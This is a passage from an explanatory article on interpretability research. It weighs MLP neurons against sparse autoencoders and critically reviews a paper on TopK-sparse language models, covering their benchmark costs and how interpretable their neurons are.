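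Even if these tests favor neurons, neurons would not replace every SAE. The neurons discussed here are in the MLPs, where a nonlinear function acts on each one separately. The residual stream adds together the outputs of many blocks, so its individual dimensions have no comparable reason to correspond to concepts, and researchers can still use an SAE to look for meaningful directions there. Researchers seem to be preparing to use both neurons and SAEs. In November 2026, Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring latents and their labels, added 8.6 million neurons from nine models.

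### Language models with TopK layers

Another way to avoid training an SAE afterwards is to make the model itself sparse. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) trained models that keep only the 64 highest values in the hidden state at each layer except the last two. To help the model adapt, they gradually reduced the other values to zero over the first fifth of training.

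The rest of a TopK model uses these sparse values directly, so there is no reconstruction error and no separate dictionary to validate. If an SAE has no latent for a concept, either the SAE missed the concept or the model doesn't represent it as a direction. The first explanation doesn't apply to a TopK model. Takahashi and colleagues could also track a neuron associated with work through training, and amplifying it made the model write about work.

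The cost in performance is considerable. The table compares the largest models, which have 24 layers and 2,048 values in the hidden state:

| Test | Ordinary model | TopK model |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) | 9.33 | 11.63 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 11.73 | 21.98 |
| Accuracy at predicting a passage's last word (LAMBADA) | 38.8% | 35.1% |
| Accuracy on easy science questions (ARC-Easy) | 64.1% | 32.6% |
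| Accuracy at choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 37.5% | 27.9% |

The paper describes the differences in accuracy as "just a few points", but the drop on ARC-Easy is over 31 points. The TopK model is not far above chance on ARC-Easy or HellaSwag, where guessing would score about 25%. Its perplexity on held-out text is about the same as the 11.76 scored by an ordinary model with half as many values in its hidden state.

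The evidence for better interpretability is partly based on how many tokens activate each neuron. In the sparse layers, a typical neuron's activity was as concentrated as if it were spread evenly over roughly 400 to 1,100 of the vocabulary's 32,000 tokens. For neurons in the ordinary model's earliest layers, the equivalent range was about 11,000 to 13,000. But a neuron can look interpretable simply because it responds to few tokens. In Anthropic's 2023 control experiment, latents from a transformer with shuffled weights, which had learned nothing, also responded to few tokens.
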